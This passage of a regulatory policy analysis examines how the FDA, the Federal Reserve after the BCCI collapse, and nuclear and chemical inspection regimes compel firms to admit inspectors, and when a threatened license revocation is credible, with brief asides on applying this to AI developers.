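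Under section 501(j), the FDA does not have to infer what conditions in the plant are like. It relies on this section in Import Alert 66-79, which covers drugs from foreign plants that refuse inspection. Under the March version of the alert (FDA, 2026), a listed company's drugs should generally stay subject to detention until the FDA has completed an inspection. The company therefore has to admit the inspectors it turned away, and may have to wait for them. It can submit a private inspector's report, but the FDA will use that only to decide how urgently to schedule its own inspection.

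This gives the FDA no leverage over a plant that sells nothing to the United States. A blocked company may also try to sell through another one. Beijing Shunxin Meihua made crude heparin, the raw material for a blood thinner. In 2014 the FDA told the company that one of its suppliers had the same address as a business already on a different import alert. The FDA concluded that the supplier and that business were the same.

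### What counts as obstruction

Congress told the FDA to define the four verbs in section 501(j). The agency issued guidance in October 2014 and replaced it in June 2024 with a version that also covers devices. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) is not binding, so a court could disagree with it. The categories overlap, and the guidance gives more examples than those below.

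| | Conduct that may make the products adulterated | Explanation the FDA may accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Leaving the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary records or staff | The plant runs once a month and asks to move the visit to a day when it is operating |
| **Denial** | Sending workers home and telling the inspector that the plant isn't making anything | The inspector arrives unannounced while the plant is closed for scheduled maintenance |
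| **Limitation** | Deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over | The inspector must first put on protective clothing to enter a sterile area |
| **Refusal** | Leaving doors locked, or ignoring the inspector's calls when people are clearly at work | No example given |

A plant may have a reasonable explanation for a delay in producing records, such as needing time to fetch them from another site or translate them into English. Even then, the delay should last no longer than the plant and the FDA have agreed.

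Photographs are more contentious because section 704 does not mention them. The FDA has long maintained that its power extends to whatever is reasonably necessary to achieve an inspection's purpose, and it considers photographs an integral part of an inspection. It may therefore treat a ban on photography as limiting the inspection, unless photography would harm the product.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A plant may black out material that the FDA has no right to inspect, such as pricing data, but not a manufacturing record just because it is commercially sensitive. Federal law separately restricts what FDA staff can disclose.

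The FDA inspected a Chinese company on March 18–22, 2024. The agency's warning letter of October 30, *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024), charged the company under section 501(j) with limiting or refusing the inspection. RAPS (2024) reported that the company had blacked out the total weights of ingredients in production records and kept the inspectors out of its manufacturing rooms.

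Inspectors also saw filling machines that were labeled clean but looked dirty and in disrepair. The company would not let them take photographs, according to Chapman (2025) in *Limiting Plant Access and Sharing Redacted Documents Results in Import Alert*. When the inspectors asked for a list of the plant's corrective actions since 2016, they received only those from 2024.

The inspectors warned the managers that they would record this as a refusal, and the managers acknowledged it. But Chapman noted that the list of findings the inspectors issued on the last day did not mention the refusal. A count of refusals based on these lists would have missed one of the clearer cases.

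### Refusing a visit that never takes place

In 2012, Congress let the FDA demand records from drug plants without visiting them, and it extended that power to device plants in a law for fiscal 2023. The FDA classifies such a demand as a mandatory remote regulatory assessment, a check from a distance that the company may not decline.

The FDA's treatment of Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, a Chinese maker of over-the-counter drugs, shows how this works. In July 2023 the company told the agency that it had shipped no drugs to the United States for several years and had no plans to. It registered again in June 2025 and resumed shipments the next month. The FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), a warning letter, sets out what followed in 2026:

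- On January 20 the FDA emailed a request for records to the company and its American agent. Neither answered.
- On February 4 the FDA asked again. The agent requested an extension to March 5, and the FDA allowed one to February 17 but heard nothing more.
- On March 2 the FDA sent a written request. The shipper confirmed delivery, but the company did not reply.
- On June 3 the FDA placed all the company's drugs on Import Alert 66-79.
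- On June 15 it sent the warning letter, gave the company 15 working days to respond, and invited it to request an inspection.

The FDA handled all of this by email and courier. It had no evidence that the drugs were either good or bad. The letter also warned that the agency might withhold approval of any new application that named the plant as a manufacturer.

The company ignored nearly everything, yet the import alert did not come until 134 days after the first request. The letter does not mention any earlier block on the company's shipments.

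It is also unclear whether section 501(j) covers a case like this. The section refers to obstructing an inspection, but Yangzhou Hongshengding failed to answer a request for records. Under FDA guidance, withholding requested records may count as delaying or limiting an inspection. That reading is persuasive when the agency needs the records to plan a visit, but less so when the request replaces the visit, because the company could argue that there was no inspection to limit.

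In its warning letter to Yangzhou Hongshengding, the FDA avoided this problem by citing section 301(e), which plainly covers a refusal to provide records. But the FDA had already placed the company on Import Alert 66-79, which rests on section 501(j). Since December 2024, the alert has expressly covered companies that do not respond to mandatory remote assessments. Congress could remove the doubt by adding records requests to section 501(j).

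### Automatic in law, optional in practice

Under the statute, a drug from a plant that obstructs an inspection "shall be deemed to be adulterated". The FDA words its own documents much more cautiously. Its guidance describes conduct that "may cause" a drug to be adulterated, and under Import Alert 66-79, border staff "may detain" shipments.

The FDA can be just as cautious in its letters to companies. During an inspection of Zhejiang Hisun Pharmaceutical in China, an analyst pulled a USB drive out of a laboratory computer and left the room with it. About 15 minutes later, managers handed over a drive, but the inspector could not tell whether it was the same one. In its 2015 letter, the FDA told the company only that drugs "may be adulterated" when a plant obstructs an inspection.

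The FDA used similar language in its March 2026 letter, *Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan Biotechnology Co., Ltd* (2026). The company's chief quality officer had admitted providing false documents about product testing, but the agency wrote only that the company "may have delayed" its inspectors' access to accurate information.

The FDA needs some discretion because the rule is broad enough to cover a late document, and it would be absurd to take a plant's whole output off the market each time one is late. But that discretion means a plant cannot be sure how the FDA will respond to a refusal, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency is treating similar plants alike.

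In *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*, Redica, a company that sells data on drug inspections, counted the cases it could find from 2008 to 2016. It identified 12 companies whose warning letters cited obstruction. Seven were in China, three in India, and one each in Japan and the United States. The FDA put only three of the 12 on its alert for refusing inspection, but it put nine, including those three, on Import Alert 66-40, which covers plants with poor manufacturing practices.

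The FDA also put the Tianjin company on the manufacturing alert in August 2024. The agency seems to prefer to cite manufacturing faults when inspectors have seen enough of a plant to find them. This is understandable, because evidence of a dirty machine is harder to dispute than a claim that a delay was unreasonable. Section 501(j) therefore matters most when a plant lets inspectors see almost nothing.

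Counts of warning letters understate refusals, because the FDA can put a company on an import alert without sending it a warning letter. In August 2018, the FDA added six companies to its import alert for refusing inspection, twice as many as Redica found on that alert for all of 2008 to 2016.

The FDA issued 22 warning letters after records requests in fiscal 2025, according to Outsourced Pharma (2026). Thirteen went to companies in China and only one to an American company, and all but two of the letters said the company was on an import alert. The figures show that the FDA readily blocks imports after a records request, but they don't measure how often it penalizes companies for not responding, because not all of these companies had refused to provide records.

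### Drugs that patients need

Blocking a plant's drugs can also hurt patients. If the plant makes much of the country's supply of a cancer drug, the FDA has to weigh the risk of using drugs from a plant it could not properly inspect against the risk of a shortage. The plant's managers can weigh the same risks and may expect the agency to hesitate.

Fresenius Kabi Oncology, an Indian maker of cancer drug ingredients on Redica's list, received a warning letter in 2013. An inspector had seen an employee trying to hide records in his pocket, and the company later told the FDA that staff had removed laboratory equipment and computers during the inspection to conceal data manipulation. Few forms of obstruction are more serious, but Redica found no import alert against the company under either heading. Fear of a shortage or the company's decision to disclose what its staff had done could explain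 that, but the published part of the letter does not show which.

Beijing Shunxin Meihua also supplied an important medicine, heparin, which hospitals depend on to prevent blood clots. On February 19, 2014, it barred inspectors from its production area and repeatedly refused them batch records. The FDA put the company on both alerts on July 22. Its possible link to a company the FDA had already blocked may have made that decision easier, and buyers could probably get crude heparin elsewhere. The decision would be harder for a plant with no ready replacement and no known fault other than refusing inspection.

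Import Alert 66-79 has no stated exception for scarce drugs. An importer can get a detained shipment released by showing that the drugs do not appear to be adulterated. To let in a scarce drug without that evidence, the FDA would have to use its discretion, either by leaving the plant off the alert or by letting its border staff admit the drug.

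## How did regulators secure access to foreign banks after BCCI?

The FDA can block drugs from a foreign plant that turns its inspectors away, and in 1991 Congress gave the Federal Reserve similar leverage over foreign banks. American examiners can enter a foreign bank's New York branch and read its files, but the managers who approve the largest loans and the records of who received the money may be in another country. Examiners have no right of entry there, and local secrecy law may forbid the bank's staff to answer their questions.

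The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited this problem for most of its 19 years. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank and, at the time, its banking supervisor, led the regulators who closed BCCI on July 5, 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that depositors and creditors would probably lose more than $10 billion.

### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

Banking supervisors distinguish a bank's home country, which licenses the bank itself, from a host country, which lets it open an office. BCCI had two main banks, one licensed in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. A minister told the British Parliament that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman bank had 63 in 28 (Hansard, 1992). Other companies in the group ran 255 more offices. The group did little business in either home country, and its managers worked in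 London.

*The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), a report by two US senators to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described how no supervisor oversaw the whole bank. Luxembourg's regulator complained that 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction, and it had no right to obtain BCCI's records in Britain. The Cayman Islands did not supervise the banks they licensed. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and left Luxembourg to lead its supervision.

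BCCI divided its auditors in the same way. Until 1987, one firm audited the Luxembourg bank and Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. Neither had the right to audit the whole group, so BCCI could move money between the two banks without either firm seeing both sides of the transfer.

In December 1985 Bank of England staff spent a week at BCCI's offices in London. One official concluded that BCCI's real head office occupied six floors of a building on Leadenhall Street, and that the Bank of England was in effect its main supervisor. He proposed offering BCCI a better status for its British branches if it moved the head office staff out of the building, but did not suggest that the Bank of England take on the main supervisor's job. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Kerry-Brown report, reproduces his memorandum. Luxembourg had suggested in 1985 that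 BCCI form a separate British company for the Bank of England to supervise, but the Bank of England discouraged the idea.

Luxembourg then pressed for a "college", a committee of supervisors from several countries. At its first meeting, in April 1988, the college discussed BCCI's very large loans to a few customers but did not ask for a plan to reduce them. The supervisors considered adding members, perhaps including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, a senior BCCI executive who also had good reason to keep the Americans out, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable.

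### The secret American bank

After American regulators stopped BCCI from openly buying a US bank, a group of Middle Eastern investors applied to buy Financial General Bankshares, a banking company in Washington. They were nominees for BCCI, meaning they would hold the shares in their own names on its behalf.

The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI was involved in the purchase and asked about it repeatedly. At a hearing in April 1981, the investors' lawyer, former Defense Secretary Clark Clifford, assured officials that there was "no function of any kind on the part of BCCI". The Federal Reserve approved the purchase that August. The acquired company, renamed First American, became the largest bank in Washington.

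Examiners could enter First American at any time, and they found nothing irregular in its dealings with BCCI. Kerry and Brown thought the Federal Reserve had missed several warnings, such as First American's 1986 purchase of a Georgia bank from another investor with close ties to BCCI. But the best evidence was in files held abroad, on the hundreds of millions of dollars BCCI had lent the investors with their First American shares as security.

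In December 1989 the Federal Reserve asked about these loans. BCCI replied that the information was confidential and that it needed the shareholders' permission to release it. These shareholders were nominees who were helping to deceive the Federal Reserve.

The Bank of England was no more helpful. It told the Federal Reserve that it had trouble getting the information, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found that the Bank was withholding what it knew in order to protect a plan to rescue BCCI, and that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

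In November 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve that an auditor's report described the loans. The Federal Reserve asked BCCI's American manager for the report. Price Waterhouse, the auditor, initially refused to let the Federal Reserve see it, but BCCI allowed one senior examiner to read it in London on December 10. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation on January 3, 1991. By March 4, less than three months after the examiner read the report, BCCI had agreed to give up First American and submit a plan for leaving the United States.

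BCCI also had its own branches in several American cities, under state licenses. In January 1990 it pleaded guilty to laundering drug money, but the Federal Reserve told Senator John Kerry that it had no power to close a state-licensed branch on those grounds.

### Refusing a bank because its structure hides too much

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to examine the supervision of BCCI. In his *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992), he concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long and had not followed up its leads vigorously enough.

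Bingham argued that under British law as it stood in 1979, the Bank of England did not need proof of fraud to keep BCCI out. If a group's structure prevented the Bank from finding out how the group did business, the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence", in a passage an MP read to the House of Commons (Hansard). Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should ban structures that prevent supervisors from seeing clearly how a group operates. His reasoning is close to that behind section 501(j) of the American drug statute, which penalizes obstruction itself.

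The two inquiries disagreed about the Bank of England's motives. The senators wrote that the Bank had "inadvertently become partner to a cover-up" when it kept BCCI's losses secret during the rescue attempt. According to the government's summary in Hansard, Bingham found no bad faith, conspiracy or cover-up. Whatever the Bank's motives, American supervisors could not count on a foreign supervisor to tell them what it knew.

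### The 1991 Act

Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. Its main provisions are in *Authority of Federal Reserve System*, section 3105 of the U.S. Code's title on banking.

A foreign bank now needs prior approval from the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors to open a branch or an agency, because a state license is no longer enough. An agency can lend but generally cannot take deposits from the American public. The U.S. Code's *Representative offices* applies a similar rule to offices that only find customers and keep in touch with them. BCCI had two of these, in Washington and Houston.

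The Federal Reserve Board may not normally approve a foreign bank's branch unless the bank is subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" by authorities in its home country. Under the Board's regulations, the home supervisor must receive enough information about the bank's worldwide operations, including its dealings with affiliates, to judge its overall condition and whether it obeys the law. BCCI would have failed this test in both of its home countries.

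The Federal Reserve Board can consider whether a foreign bank has given adequate assurances that it will supply the information the Board needs about the bank and its affiliates to enforce American law. The assurances cover affiliates because a bank could otherwise hide problem loans by moving them to a sister company.

The Federal Reserve Board may examine any American office of a foreign bank. It may close a state-licensed office if the bank is not adequately supervised in its home country. It may also do so if the bank has broken the law or engaged in unsafe practices and its continued presence would be against the public interest. For an office with a federal license, the Board recommends closure to the Comptroller of the Currency.

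Under the U.S. Code, the Board must apply the test of home supervision but "may take into account" a group of other standards, including the information assurance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's summary of the Act makes the assurance sound compulsory. This discretion has mattered little in practice because the Board routinely asks for assurances, but a later Board could approve a bank with weaker ones without breaking the statute.

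Congress also loosened the home supervision test in 1996, so the Board can now approve a bank whose home authorities are still actively working toward consolidated supervision, if all other factors support approval.

### What happens when secrecy law gets in the way

A foreign bank cannot sensibly promise to break its own country's law. The Federal Reserve's approval orders deal with this in a fairly standard way, as in its August 2008 order for a New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC).

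The Board first reviewed the restrictions on disclosure in the countries where ICBC operated and contacted the relevant authorities about access to information. ICBC agreed to provide the information the Board considered necessary about its own operations and those of its affiliates. Where a law prohibited disclosure, ICBC promised to help the Board obtain any necessary consents or waivers from third parties. As a condition of approval, the Board could require ICBC to end its activities in the United States if restrictions on information later interfered with the Board's ability to enforce American law.

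Suppose an examiner in New York wants to know who controls a company that has borrowed from ICBC in Beijing, and Chinese law forbids the bank to reveal this without the customer's consent. ICBC has to ask for that consent. If the customer refuses, ICBC can obey Chinese law and withhold the name, but it may lose its New York branch, and the Board would not need a Chinese court to agree.

ICBC entered under the 1996 exception because the Board found that China was still working toward consolidated supervision. The Board did not find that the bank met the full test until 2012, so ICBC's American branch operated for several years under a home supervisor that had not yet met the Act's main standard. This made ICBC's own assurances more important.

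### The international version

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, had already agreed in 1983 on how to divide responsibility for international banks. In 1992 it reinforced that agreement with minimum standards, which the British government placed in the House of Commons Library that July, according to Hansard. There were four:

- A capable home supervisor should oversee every international bank on a consolidated basis.
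- A bank should get consent from both its home and host supervisors before opening an office abroad.
- Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from their banks' foreign offices.
- A host supervisor that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

The Basel Committee cannot enforce its standards, so each country has to put them into its own law. The fourth standard gives home countries a reason to do so, because their banks may otherwise be unable to expand abroad. In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive requiring a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. This would have ruled out BCCI's combination of a Luxembourg charter and a London headquarters.

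Under the Basel Committee's Core Principles, last revised in 2024, the home supervisor still oversees the whole group, the host still supervises the local operations, and the two share information. Large international banks now normally have a college of supervisors led by the home supervisor, whereas no member of BCCI's college was willing to take responsibility for the whole bank.

Under both the American Act and the Basel standards, regulators can withhold entry to a market until a firm makes information outside their territory available. This does not give them a right to enter a foreign office. The same approach could work on other firms that keep important operations abroad, including AI developers, if they value the market more than their secrecy.

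### Promises in a crisis

A bank with nothing to hide can easily give a written assurance when it applies for a license. The Federal Reserve also relied on assurances in 1981, and they were false. The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 lets the Board close an office if a bank breaks its promise, but that threat works best on a healthy bank that wants to stay, since a bank close to failure may have more to lose by telling the truth than by lying.

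A bank can also move its records to another country. In April 1990 the Bank of England agreed to let BCCI transfer its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, whose government was about to become the majority owner. Federal Reserve investigators who went there in March 1991 could not search the files themselves and had to request categories of files, which Abu Dhabi had brought to their hotel suite. These files contained vital evidence about the other shareholders but, as senators investigating BCCI expected, nothing useful about Abu Dhabi's own dealings with the bank. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Abu Dhabi* describes how Abu Dhabi repeatedly promised to produce witnesses and documents and broke those promises.

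The Federal Reserve was also in a poor position to demand full disclosure from Abu Dhabi, which was providing about $190 million to keep the financially troubled First American open. Kerry and Brown concluded that officials could not press Abu Dhabi as hard as they pressed the other shareholders while also asking it for money.

Even a competent home supervisor may not tell foreign regulators about a bank's problems. In July 1995 a trader at the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank, confessed to his managers that he had hidden losses of about $1.1 billion. Daiwa told Japan's Ministry of Finance in early August, but neither the bank nor the ministry told the American authorities until mid-September. That November, federal and state regulators ordered Daiwa to end its American banking business within about three months. The order punished the concealment, but American supervisors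 had still not received the information when they needed it.

The Act also binds only banks that want to operate in the United States. If BCCI had sent money to a bank in a secrecy haven with no American business, the Federal Reserve would have had no power over that bank, even under the Act. Auditors can be out of reach too. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Price Waterhouse's British partnership refused a Senate subpoena for its BCCI reports, arguing that British law prohibited disclosure and that it did no business in the United States.

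Regulators can rely less on a foreign bank's promises if they directly supervise more of the bank. Kerry and Brown recommended that foreign banks form separately capitalized holding companies in the United States as a condition of their licenses. In 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a similar rule for foreign banks with large American subsidiaries. The American holding company has its own capital and board, so the Federal Reserve can supervise it much as it would a domestic one. But the holding company does not include the foreign bank's branches. These are legally part of the parent bank, and examiners still depend on the parent and its home supervisor for much of the information they need.

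## Can a national license oblige a private firm to admit international inspectors?

A treaty binds the governments that join it, but companies often own the buildings that inspectors want to enter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, cannot fine an American utility or revoke its license. Unless domestic law required a plant manager to admit IAEA inspectors, he could legally turn them away, even though his refusal might put the United States in breach of an agreement.

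A government can require companies to admit international inspectors under its own law. If the companies already need a license, the regulator can make this a condition of the license, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for nuclear sites. Many of the chemical plants that international inspectors visit hold no comparable license, and at those plants the US government needs the owner's consent or a warrant.

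### What the United States offered

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that track nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the United States, which accepted safeguards voluntarily. The State Department submits a list of eligible facilities to Congress for review, and the IAEA chooses sites from it. The IAEA has chosen only a small share of them because it gains little from looking for secret weapons production in a country that already has nuclear weapons. American plants have therefore seldom had to meet the safeguards requirements in full.

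The government leaves facilities of direct national security significance off the list and exempts them from Part 75 of the NRC's regulations, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, which imposes the IAEA's requirements on companies. A company can tell the government that a site is sensitive, but only the government can exclude it.

In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA "complementary access" to more places, including uranium mines, companies that make certain nuclear equipment, and every building on a site that the IAEA has selected from the list. Before the government declares a place to the IAEA, each agency with a security interest in it must examine it, and the President must give Congress 60 days' notice. Under the U.S. Code, security assessments must be repeated at least every five years, and inspectors cannot come from countries that the United States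 designates as sponsors of terrorism.

### How the duty reaches a licensee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) put the Protocol into the agency's licensing rules. The rule took effect on December 23, 2008, the day it was published. The agency did not invite comments because the rule concerned foreign affairs and the agency had no discretion to change what the treaty and statute required.

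The 2008 rule added a sentence to the standard license conditions for companies that hold byproduct material, which is mostly radioactive material from reactors. Under that sentence, the licensee "shall also permit verification" by the IAEA. Section 50.78 puts the same duty on reactor owners and applicants for reactor licenses. Both provisions refer to Part 75 for the details.

For an inspection under Part 75, the IAEA notifies the State Department, which passes the notice to the NRC, and the NRC writes to the plant. The inspectors must carry IAEA credentials and have the NRC's authorization for the dates of the visit. If the NRC has not confirmed an inspector's credentials, the plant must keep that person out and telephone the NRC within an hour. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout.

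The IAEA inspectors may read the plant's nuclear material accounts, check its measuring instruments, obtain duplicate samples, and arrange to install seals and monitoring equipment. Their job is to find out whether any nuclear material is missing, so they can see far less of the plant than a resident inspector from the NRC, who also checks safety equipment such as backup pumps.

A licensee can object to details of an inspection, but Part 75 gives it no veto:

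- If the date would unduly disrupt work, or key staff are away, it should consult the NRC immediately.
- It may ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, the document stays somewhere that IAEA inspectors can still read it.
- It may propose a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, to limit what the inspectors learn about it.
- It need not do anything that would break its license or an NRC order.

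For complementary access, the government can also use "managed access", which means hiding sensitive items while still letting the inspectors do their work. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment or log off computers.

The IAEA and the US government negotiate a facility attachment, a document that sets out how safeguards will work at a particular plant. The plant's operator can comment on a draft, and the NRC then amends the operator's license to carry out the terms. If the operator does not agree to the amendment, the NRC can impose it by order.

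If a plant breaks these rules, the NRC can ask a court for an injunction, seek fines, or suspend or revoke the plant's license. Willfully breaking the inspection rules under the original safeguards agreement can also be a crime, but Part 75 now exempts the provisions that implement the Additional Protocol from criminal penalties.

Part 75 also covers companies licensed by state governments, which regulate some nuclear material under agreements with the NRC. The NRC can take enforcement action against these companies, but it cannot revoke a license it did not issue.

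### A right to refuse, even with a license?

Congress passed a separate act in 2006 to implement the Additional Protocol, and it fits awkwardly with Part 75. As codified, the act requires US officials to "seek or have the consent" of a site's owner or operator before entering for complementary access. The owner or operator may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant without telling the company.

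The consent section makes no exception for NRC licensees, but Part 75 requires them to allow the same visits and mentions neither consent nor a warrant. The NRC could argue that a licensee consented when it accepted the license and the duty that came with it. It made a similar argument in 1979 about its own inspectors. The company could reply that a regulation cannot remove a right to refuse that Congress granted. The wording of the act seems to favor the company, although a refusal would probably only delay the visit until the government got a warrant.

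To get a warrant, the government must show either that it chose the site under a neutral plan or that specific evidence gives it probable cause to believe the company reported false or incomplete information. Anyone who willfully obstructs access that the act authorizes can be fined up to $25,000 for each day.

The act has an exception that lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows, when the Protocol requires access on two hours' notice or less. Such short notice typically applies when IAEA inspectors are already at a site and ask to see another building there. Such an entry is probably easiest to defend at a licensed nuclear plant, given the Supreme Court's remark about nuclear power in *Dewey*.

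The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles commercial sites outside the NRC's responsibility. Its rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access*, follow the act's consent procedure. The IAEA must give the United States at least 24 hours' notice. BIS then notifies the company, which has four hours to consent before BIS seeks a warrant. If the IAEA gives only 24 hours' notice and the company uses all four hours, the government has at most 20 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors are due.

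Companies may be more willing to let inspectors in if the visit cannot lead to trouble with other regulators. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* bars staff of the federal environmental, workplace-safety and mine-safety agencies from taking part in visits to private sites.

### Canada puts it in the license

Canada has no nuclear weapons, so it must accept safeguards on nuclear material throughout the country. Under Canada's nuclear licensing statute, the regulator may not issue or renew a license unless it believes the applicant will make adequate provision for measures required by the country's international obligations. A general regulation requires every licensee to take "all necessary measures" to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreements.

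The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy* requires every licensee it covers to "provide access to IAEA inspectors". The IAEA usually gives a day to a week's notice of an inspection, but it can arrive unannounced at facilities with larger amounts of nuclear material. For complementary access, it must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on site. Licensees must also install monitoring equipment on request and may not break the IAEA's seals.

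The document binds an existing licensee only if the regulator has included it in the license or in the licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments against which the regulator judges the licensee. The regulator therefore has to update older licenses to make the detailed rules apply. Licensees whose licenses lack those rules still cannot avoid IAEA inspectors, because the general regulation applies to them. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission was already putting safeguards conditions in nuclear facilities' operating licenses by 2006.

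Licensees have worried about how much they would be agreeing to. OPG, Ontario's publicly owned power company, asked about IAEA equipment in its comments on a draft of the document: "Do we install whatever they want?" The published version, from 2018, provides for consultation before a request to install equipment. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission consulted on a revised draft between February and April 2026.

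### Chemical plants without a comparable license

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect private plants, many of which make ordinary industrial products. According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a plant site can be inspected if it made more than 200 metric tons of certain organic chemicals in the previous year. For the most dangerous chemicals on the Convention's lists, the threshold is 100 grams.

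Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant is subject to inspection because of what it makes or uses, whether or not it holds a license. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the government to ask for the owner's consent, and the owner can refuse without giving a reason. BIS waits four hours before seeking a warrant, as it does at nuclear sites under the Commerce Department. The United States and the OPCW may have a facility agreement on how to inspect the plant, but the U.S. Code forbids the agreement from limiting the owner's right to refuse. The NRC, by contrast, can write a nuclear plant's facility attachment into its license over the owner's objection.

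A judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the government's affidavit covers the points listed in the U.S. Code. The affidavit must show that the Convention is in force, that the plant is subject to inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. For plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals, the OPCW must choose at random, weighting the selection by geography and what it knows about each site. The government must also show that such a plant has not already had more than one routine inspection that year, and that the inspection would not bring the national total for these plants above 20.

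A challenge inspection, which one member of the Convention can demand if it suspects another of cheating, is much harder to impose on a firm. If the owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. BIS helps the Justice Department seek the warrant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

This protects the owner most when another country may most want an answer. The accusing country might have a spy's tip that it will not share with an American judge. Without other evidence, the United States could be unable to get the warrant even if it wanted to allow the inspection. The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

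### The two routes compared

| | Nuclear licensee, original safeguards agreement | Commercial site, Additional Protocol | Chemical plant, routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner's consent** | Part 75 does not ask for it | Four hours to give it | Four hours to give it |
| **If the owner refuses** | NRC can order compliance and act against the license | Government seeks an administrative warrant | Government seeks an administrative warrant |
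| **Likely constitutional basis** | Close regulation of the nuclear industry | Consent or warrant | Consent or warrant |
| **Who can exclude a site on security grounds** | US government | US government | President |

The license route should be faster when an owner objects, because the government does not need to go to a judge first. It also gives the regulator more penalties to choose from. The warrant route is slower, but a court is less likely to find the entry unlawful, and the government can use it against a company that no agency licenses. Neither route guarantees same-day entry if a company physically blocks inspectors, since the NRC might still need a court order.

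### How far a license can carry a treaty

A regulator can use a license to carry out a treaty only if the licensing statute allows it. Canada's statute makes international obligations part of the licensing decision. The NRC cited section 122 of the Atomic Energy Act for its rule on reactor owners. That section requires the agency to give maximum effect to the policies in international arrangements. A regulator whose statute mentioned only safety would be more open to the objection that admitting foreign inspectors does not make the plant safer.

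The statute also has to cover the companies that the treaty covers. The Additional Protocol applies to factories that make zirconium tubes for nuclear fuel or parts for enrichment machines, which may hold no nuclear material and need no NRC license. The United States dealt with these companies through the 2006 act, the Commerce Department and warrants. A treaty that covers an industry's suppliers as well as its main firms would probably need a similar combination, unless the legislature required the suppliers to get licenses too.

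Secret sites are a harder problem, because someone hiding a banned activity is unlikely to apply for a license to do it. The IAEA may ask to visit a site the United States has not declared, but the US government must agree. If the owner then refuses, a vague suspicion probably would not satisfy either test for a warrant under the 2006 act.

A license condition also leaves the national government to decide whether inspectors come. Part 75 requires plants to admit only inspectors whose visit the NRC has approved. If the United States withheld approval, the IAEA could complain of a breach of the agreement, but it could not use the plant's license to get in.

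## Is the threat of losing the license credible?

Revoking a reactor's license or a bank's charter because the firm turned inspectors away would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A closed reactor's customers would need electricity from somewhere else, and closing a large bank could damage other banks. Boeing had orders for more than 6,200 commercial aircraft at the end of April 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. If the FAA revoked Boeing's production certificate, many airlines would go short of planes. Managers at firms like these may reasonably doubt that a regulator would ever carry out the threat.

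### When refusing pays

Let G be what a firm gains by refusing access, L what it loses if the regulator imposes a sanction, and q the probability that the regulator does so. A firm that cares only about money will refuse when G is greater than q times L:

G > qL

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has a fault inspectors would find, and that hiding it is worth $50 million. Losing its license would cost the firm $10 billion, but its managers put the chance of that at 0.1%. The expected cost of refusing inspection is only $10 million, so they keep the inspectors out. If the regulator instead fines the firm $1 million a day, the refusal lasts 90 days, and the chance of the fine is 90%, the expected cost is $81 million, and the firm does better to let the inspectors in.

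The threat would also work if the managers put the chance of revocation above 0.5%. That threshold is low, but they have little reason to believe the chance is even that high if the regulator has never revoked a comparable license.

A near-certain penalty can also fail to deter if it is small enough. The fine on a bank whose affiliate refuses examiners is $5,000 a day, which would take more than 27 years to reach $50 million. The U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* allows a larger fine when a national bank knowingly breaks the national banking laws and causes a substantial loss or gain by doing so. The bank can then owe up to $1 million a day or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. Those laws include the examination statute, so this penalty could probably apply to a bank that profited heavily from a refusal.

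The model leaves out the managers' own interests, such as their fear of prosecution, and treats q and L as independent. In practice, a regulator has the most reason to hesitate to revoke a license when the public depends heavily on the firm, so q tends to fall as a firm grows. An AI developer could gain the same protection if many other businesses relied on its models.

### Has anyone lost a license?

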